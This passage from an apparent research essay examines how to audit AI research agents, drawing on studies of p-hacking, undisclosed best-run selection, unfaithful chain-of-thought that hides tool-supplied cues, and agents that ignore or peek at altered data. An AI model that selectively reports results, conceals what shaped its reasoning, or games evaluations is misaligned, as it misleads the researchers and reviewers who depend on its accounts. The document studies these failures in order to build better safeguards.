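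In the logs, an anti-immigration agent took a negative estimate from a simple regression as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. A pro-immigration agent took almost the same estimate as a sign of possible confounding between countries and decided to add controls. Either response would look reasonable in a report. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 final analyses, and in a sample of 40, most of the human expert reviewers found none in 31. These reviewers saw a summary of the chosen model but not the other 99 models.

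Other studies suggest that telling an agent what to believe about a hypothesis matters less than telling it to look for support. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran 4,946 analyses of three datasets. Telling agents that a hypothesis was plausible or implausible made a modest difference. But the share that found support differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most sceptical agents and those encouraged to look for it. An AI auditor read the full transcripts and rejected a third of the runs, including more than half of those with instructions to seek support. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the difference but did not remove it.

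Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave the immigration question to Claude Code and Codex, 20 times each. With a neutral prompt, Claude Code concluded twice that the data supported the hypothesis. When asked for the results that best fitted the hypothesis, it reached that conclusion 18 times, although its estimates had hardly changed. For Codex, the number rose only from three to five.

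Most of Claude Code's change came from the 12 of 20 plans that had no rule for what would count as support. At least ten of those 12 runs ended in support. Even a perfect log of the estimates would not have shown that the rule was missing. The record also needs the rule that turns estimates into a verdict and the date the agent wrote it.

Agents can also select their best results without properly disclosing it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a case study in which agents repeated nearly the same training run many times and submitted the best run for each dataset. The papers mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although the transcripts show that the agents were aware of it.

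#### How unusual is the reported result?

A log of many analyses makes it possible to calculate where the reported one falls among them. Miao and colleagues propose the *m-value* for this:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at or below the reported one, share at or above it).

If 15 of 1,000 acceptable analyses gave a result as low as the reported one, m is 2 × 0.015 = 0.03. For the immigration question, the agents produced 4,392 acceptable analyses, and the middle 95 per cent of their results ranged from a strongly significant negative effect to a significant positive one. Of the results that human teams had reported, 13.5 per cent fell outside that range.

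But an unusual result isn't necessarily wrong. Suppose 970 of 1,000 analyses at the back-pain clinic didn't adjust for severity and gave −20 points, while 30 did and gave +10. The correct answer, +10, would have an m-value of only 0.06. A low m-value is a good reason to ask why the agent chose that analysis, and the licence should record the reason.

#### Fixing the analysis before the results arrive

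A reader with a complete trace can take a search into account after it has been done. Preregistration instead limits the search, because researchers publish their plan before they see the results, but then they can't improve the plan as they learn.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, propose Lock Before Reveal, a compromise for randomised experiments. The results arrive in batches. The agent must commit to its analysis of each batch before seeing that batch's results, and may use those results only to improve its analysis of later batches.

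To see why this works, suppose the dental practice tosses a coin to decide who gets a text, and the agent predicts each patient's chance of attending with and without one. Each patient then gets a score:

- With a text: (prediction with − prediction without) + 2 × (outcome − prediction with)
- Without a text: (prediction with − prediction without) − 2 × (outcome − prediction without)

The outcome is 1 if the patient attends and 0 otherwise. For a patient who will attend only with a text, the true effect is 1. The agent predicts 0.80 with a text and 0.75 without. The score is 0.05 + 2 × 0.20 = 0.45 if the coin flip assigns the patient a text, and 0.05 + 2 × 0.75 = 1.55 if it doesn't. The average of the two scores is exactly the true effect, 1, even though the predictions were poor.

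The errors cancel for any predictions the agent fixed before the batch's coin tosses and outcomes became known. An agent that sees the results first can choose predictions that push the score up or down, so the errors may not cancel.

The test used experiments with no real effect, where 5 per cent of analyses should give a false positive. Across eleven language models, the rate was 11.1 per cent when the models could search through all the results and pick an analysis. It was 6.8 per cent under the Lock Before Reveal rule and 7.5 per cent for each model's first analysis, before any search. The rule removed the excess due to searching, but the rate stayed above 5 per cent for some other reason.

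Lock Before Reveal needs known assignment probabilities and results that the agent hasn't seen, so it doesn't work for analyses of old records. Ordinary preregistration has a similar weakness. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that researchers can run an available language model as often as they like before they register a plan for using it. It proposes registering the plan for a model that nobody can run yet. The dental practice could similarly register a plan for next year's bookings.

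### Reasons that did not produce the conclusion

A trace contains what the agent did and wrote, but the agent's written reasoning may leave out what decided the answer. Researchers often test this by planting a hint in a question. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight models this way. When the hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged it in 39.7 to 89.9 per cent of cases across the models.

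These rates depend on the marking method. Young's companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates of 69.7, 74.4 and 82.6 per cent.

Research agents get much of their information from files and tools, where the problem seems to be worse. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models information about a user's preferences. When their answers followed those preferences, every model was less likely to write that it had tailored the answer if the information came from a tool than if it came from the user's message. The same was true if the model had to infer the preference from raw material such as emails. Telling the models that somebody would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably help. If the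 dental practice's emails show that the manager hopes the texts work, an agent might favor that conclusion without recording the manager's influence.

The written reasoning can also continue long after the model has settled on its answer, according to research cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026).

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested whether agents' answers depended on the data. They used 18 questions about gene activity in cells and altered the data so that the evidence for the original answer disappeared or supported a different answer. Agents running on Claude models were right 95 per cent of the time with the original data and 83 per cent with no data. They answered correctly and responded properly to both alterations only 41 per cent of the time. In one run, the agent noted that the gene PECAM1 was missing from the dataset, then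 gave PECAM1 as its answer.

Zhang and Li also prove that the record of a single run can't show whether an agent would change its answer if the data changed. Two agents that differ in this way could leave identical records on the original data, so an auditor has to run the agent again on altered data to find out.

#### Does this matter if the certificate is valid?

The usual defence is that a certificate only has to be valid, no matter how the agent reached its conclusion, and this is sound for a single argument. A certificate for the PECAM1 answer would fail because the dataset has no measurements of that gene.

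Checking the argument can also expose false explanations. In *Position*, Eulig (2026) asked agents to distinguish two kinds of particle, muons and electrons, by when their light reached a simulated detector. In 7 of 28 runs, the method worked on the data the agent presented, but the explanation contradicted the agent's own data or claimed too much. Three agents wrote that electrons produce the sharper early burst of light. But in their own data, at 10 metres, 37 per cent of the muons' light arrived in the first nanosecond, compared with 17 per cent of the electrons'. A reader can find this error by recomputing the figures, without knowing how the agents arrived at their explanation.

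The defence fails when the agent chose its certificate from many possible ones. Suppose the agent has data from 20 dental practices. Each practice has enough patients for a test to detect a real effect 80 per cent of the time, and the test has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive if there is no effect. The agent submits one certificate, which reports a significant effect at one practice.

| When the agent chose the practice | Chance of such a certificate if texts work | Chance if they don't | Ratio |
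|---|---|---|---|
| Before seeing any results | 80% | 5% | 16 |
| After seeing all 20 results | Almost 100% | 64% | 1.6 |

A reader who starts out 50 per cent sure that texts work should end up 94 per cent sure in the first case but only 61 per cent sure in the second. The certificate could be word for word the same in both cases, even though its 5 per cent figure describes a procedure that the agent followed only in the first.

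An agent can select assumptions in the same way. It could try several causal graphs and submit the one that gives the desired sign, and the certificate would be valid given that graph. The pro-immigration agent may have been right to raise confounding, but the other agent did not raise it about the same estimate.

A certificate should therefore also list the assumption that the agent chose the analysis and premises without knowing what result they would give. The trace is the evidence for that assumption.

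### Naming the wrong assumption

An agent can also be good at calculating effects but bad at judging whether the data are sufficient to calculate them. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tests both skills. Each task includes an invented story, a table of data and a question, and the correct answer comes from a hidden causal model. If the effect can't be determined from the data, the correct answer is to abstain.

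In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. The soil's permeability affects both irrigation and erosion, but nobody measured it. An agent that simply adjusts for the recorded variables would have to assume that irrigation and erosion have no hidden common cause, which contradicts the story.

The table shows four of the models. The middle column covers tasks with a right-or-wrong answer, including every task where the agent wrongly abstained or should have abstained.

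| Model | Right-or-wrong tasks correct | Typical error on numerical tasks (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1% | 0.084 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.4% | 0.186 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 0.223 |
| GLM 5.3 | 72.8% | 0.080 |

GLM 5.3 was as accurate as GPT-6 Astra on the numerical tasks but made far more mistakes on the others. An accurate estimate is therefore poor evidence that the agent was justified in making it. The middle column is an imperfect measure of how well an agent judges when an estimate is justified, because it mixes abstentions with other questions and covers only about 34 tasks per run.

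The ID algorithm could make this decision instead, but the agent, or preferably a person, would still have to draw the graph. The benchmark's stories mention every important cause, including the unmeasured ones, but real farm records wouldn't mention permeability.

### How readers respond to a record

A certificate might also make people trust a claim too much. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite earlier research on automation in general, showing that people over-trust automation that appears competent and abandon algorithms after seeing them make a mistake. Certificates could plausibly have both effects, since a page of theorems and passed tests can make a system look competent, and a withdrawn claim shows people that it made a mistake.

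In Miao and colleagues' study, experts reviewed summaries that listed the outcome, sample, controls and statistical method, much as a certificate would. They approved most of the analyses on both sides of each question and agreed only weakly about which ones had serious errors. Published claims of robustness can also mislead. Five of the ten management studies included such a claim that Gao and Xiao's re-analysis of the study's own data didn't support. AI reviewers don't fully solve the problem either, since Zhang and Li found that language-model judges sometimes rewarded answers that ignored the altered data.

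Long lists of assumptions can also go unread. If 500 certificates all state that one patient's treatment didn't affect another's, people will probably stop reading that line, even on the one certificate where it is false. It seems better to start with the assumption that matters most and state what would follow if it failed. The dental certificate could begin, "If receptionists favoured reliable patients as much as our test allows, the effect would be 2.7 points instead of 5," and then give the full list.

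Designers could test whether certificates help readers catch false assumptions by planting false ones in some certificates and counting how many readers find them. Queen and colleagues did something similar with errors in research projects.

### What hashes and signatures prove

A matching hash shows only that a file is unaltered, and a digital signature also shows that the holder of a particular key approved it. Neither shows that the contents are true. If the dental practice's manager was wrong about how the receptionists chose patients, the signed file still contains that mistake.

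A signed log can still be incomplete. An agent could run 20 analyses, delete 19 and sign a log of the one that remains. If each entry contains a hash of the previous one, an auditor can detect a later deletion, but not an analysis that someone ran on another computer and never logged. The system that holds the data and runs the code should write the log, because it can record every request.

Publishing the hash of a plan can help with preregistration, because it proves that the plan existed by that date. But a researcher could publish the hashes of 20 different plans and later reveal only the one that worked. A registry can discourage this by showing how many plans each researcher has registered.

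A date also doesn't show what the agent had already seen when it wrote the plan. In trial runs for Gao and Xiao's study, agents found and copied other agents' outputs, so the researchers isolated the agents. While Zhang and Li were developing their tests, one agent learned from a file name inside a compressed file that the data had been altered. Signed logs of those runs would still have been authentic. Showing that an agent chose its analysis without knowing the results requires somebody to keep the results from it, and the record should name that person.
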